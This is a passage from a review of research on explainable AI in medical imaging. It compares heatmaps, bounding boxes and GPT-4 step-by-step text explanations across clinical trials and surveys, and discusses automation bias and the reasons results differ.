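Other trials found no clear benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three steps. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a map made with SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over slightly noisy copies of the image. The gain from adding the map, equal to a fifth of a scan per surgeon, was not significant. Kayser and colleagues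 mention a 2023 study by Jennifer Tang's group in which maps of suspicious areas did not help readers detect lung nodules on chest X-rays. That task resembled the one in which radiologists had raised fewer false alarms.

### Step-by-step text in the LMU trial

The largest gain among the recent studies came from text explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial led from LMU Munich in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The trial randomly assigned them to work without AI, with a GPT-4 diagnosis and little or no explanation, with a list of GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, or with GPT-4's step-by-step account of how it reached its answer. Radiologists given the step-by-step account were 12.2 points more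 accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the steps helped radiologists recognise errors. LMU München's press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, makes the same claim. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. It gives ranges because the researchers counted correct and incorrect explanations separately.

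| Display | Accuracy of the AI alone | Same answer when AI was right | Same answer when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step text | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The explanation fits the comparison with the list, since radiologists who saw a list followed a wrong first item far more often than those who saw the steps followed wrong advice. It does not fit the comparison with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with and without the steps. Agreement with right advice was higher with the steps, but only by a few points if the bare diagnosis had come with a correct rationale.

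The groups also received advice of different quality, because GPT-4 solved 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its steps and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One more case with right advice can add up to five points to a group's score, which is most of the 7.2-point lead. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the AI had done equally well or badly in every format, the step-by-step group scored 94.0%, the list group 95.8%, the diagnosis-only group 89.6% and the group without AI 77.6%, and the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this selection removes cases in which the format could have made a larger difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's errors still favoured the step-by-step format.

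The trial is good evidence that advice from a fairly accurate model can help radiologists, but weaker evidence that the format of the explanation matters. It had no heatmap group, so it cannot show whether heatmaps help or whether text works better. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so much of the benefit could have come from radiologists following its advice more often.

The LMU trial's result for text looks quite different from Kayser's, where text made people follow wrong advice. Kayser's explanations were brief statements in the style of a radiology report, whereas the GPT-4 explanations in the LMU trial averaged 189 words and gave reasons that a reader could check one by one. The LMU trial also recruited radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, who had more knowledge to check those reasons against. Either difference could explain the contrast.

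### What doctors prefer

In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 33 people rated displays for chest X-rays, including a heatmap, a box, a written report and a chatbot. The paper calls them physicians, but 15% were medical students, and only 12% specialised in radiology. They gave each display a score from 1 to 5 on several questions:

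| Display | Easy to understand | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis without explanation | 3.24 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The heatmap scored lower than no explanation at all on each of these questions. Wagner and Schlippe conclude that heatmaps slow diagnosis, but the scores are opinions, not measured times. Kayser's measurements also suggest that heatmaps slow diagnosis. For text, they conflict with the ratings, because Kayser's participants took longer with text than with a heatmap.

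For each display, participants also diagnosed one case with a correct AI diagnosis and one with an incorrect AI diagnosis. Half trusted the incorrect ones. False diagnoses were most common with the heatmap, but each display had only one case with an incorrect AI diagnosis, so the heatmap's case may have been harder. Even with the favourite display, the box with a report, 32% of diagnoses were false. The survey shows which displays doctors would like to have, but not which ones would prevent mistakes.

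One example display does show an advantage of text over heatmaps. The AI's diagnosis was atelectasis (partial lung collapse), but the report below it described a small pocket of air outside the lung and otherwise clear lungs. A reader can notice that contradiction without looking at the X-ray. A heatmap highlighting the pocket of air would only have shown colour near the edge of the chest, and the reader would have had to work out that the highlighted area suggested a different diagnosis.

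### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the question clinicians had to answer. When the question is whether an X-ray shows a lesion, the location is nearly the whole reason for the answer, and a radiologist can inspect it and decide. Finding the cause of lung failure requires more than a location, and in Jabbour's trial the explanations did little to help clinicians spot the faulty model. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes a similar limit in working out how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions and catch local errors, but not judge how the AI had arrived at the stage. Another followed clinical reasoning more closely and earned the most trust, but took more mental effort.

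Expertise also matters, but its effect is not simple. Kayser and colleagues cite work by Susanne Gaube's group in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who were not specialists in the task. In the experiment by Yi's group, when the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The boxes were also tighter when the stated confidence was high, so the physicians may have been responding to the boxes or to the confidence. Most of Jabbour's clinicians would have had less practice than a radiologist in recognising low bone density on an X-ray. Radiologists might have noticed the bias more often, but the trial did not include them as a comparison group.

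Kayser's maps came from a coarse 7 by 7 grid, and a poor map can mislead even if heatmaps are sound in principle. Some developers therefore build the explanation into the network instead of computing it afterwards. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports gains from such a network in screening for early retinopathy, using 60 photographs, a quarter of which the AI had misclassified. But better maps would not have solved the problem in Jabbour's trial, where clinicians still followed the model when the explanations highlighted the irrelevant feature.

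The timing of the advice may also have affected the results. Kayser's participants saw the verdict together with the X-ray and were asked whether they agreed, so the verdict already framed the question. Yi's physicians first examined the X-ray alone. A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to ask clinicians for their own opinion first, but this may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial with general practitioners in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. In the sum, late advice probably lowers both $G$ and $L$.

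Most of these readers also had more time than a busy clinic would give them. The LMU trial had no upper time limit, and Kayser's participants took enforced breaks. Even so, Kayser's participants spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones, which suggests that an incorrect one did not usually make them look again. Practice could help, since assistance in Sayres's experiment slowed the ophthalmologists at first, but their grading time fell as they gained experience with it.

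Finally, the experiments contained far more wrong advice than a hospital would accept, in most of them between a fifth and a half of cases. They need wrong advice to measure $L$, but people who meet a mistake every few minutes learn to be suspicious, and in an experiment no patient suffers if they don't. With a product that is right 95% of the time, a reader may go through a whole list without seeing an error and stop looking for one. Even experienced breast-screening readers missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a map that lowered clinicians' accuracy on wrong advice by ten points would lower their overall accuracy by only half a point. Few trials could detect that change, although all the harm would fall on patients whose doctor was the only safeguard against the AI's mistake.
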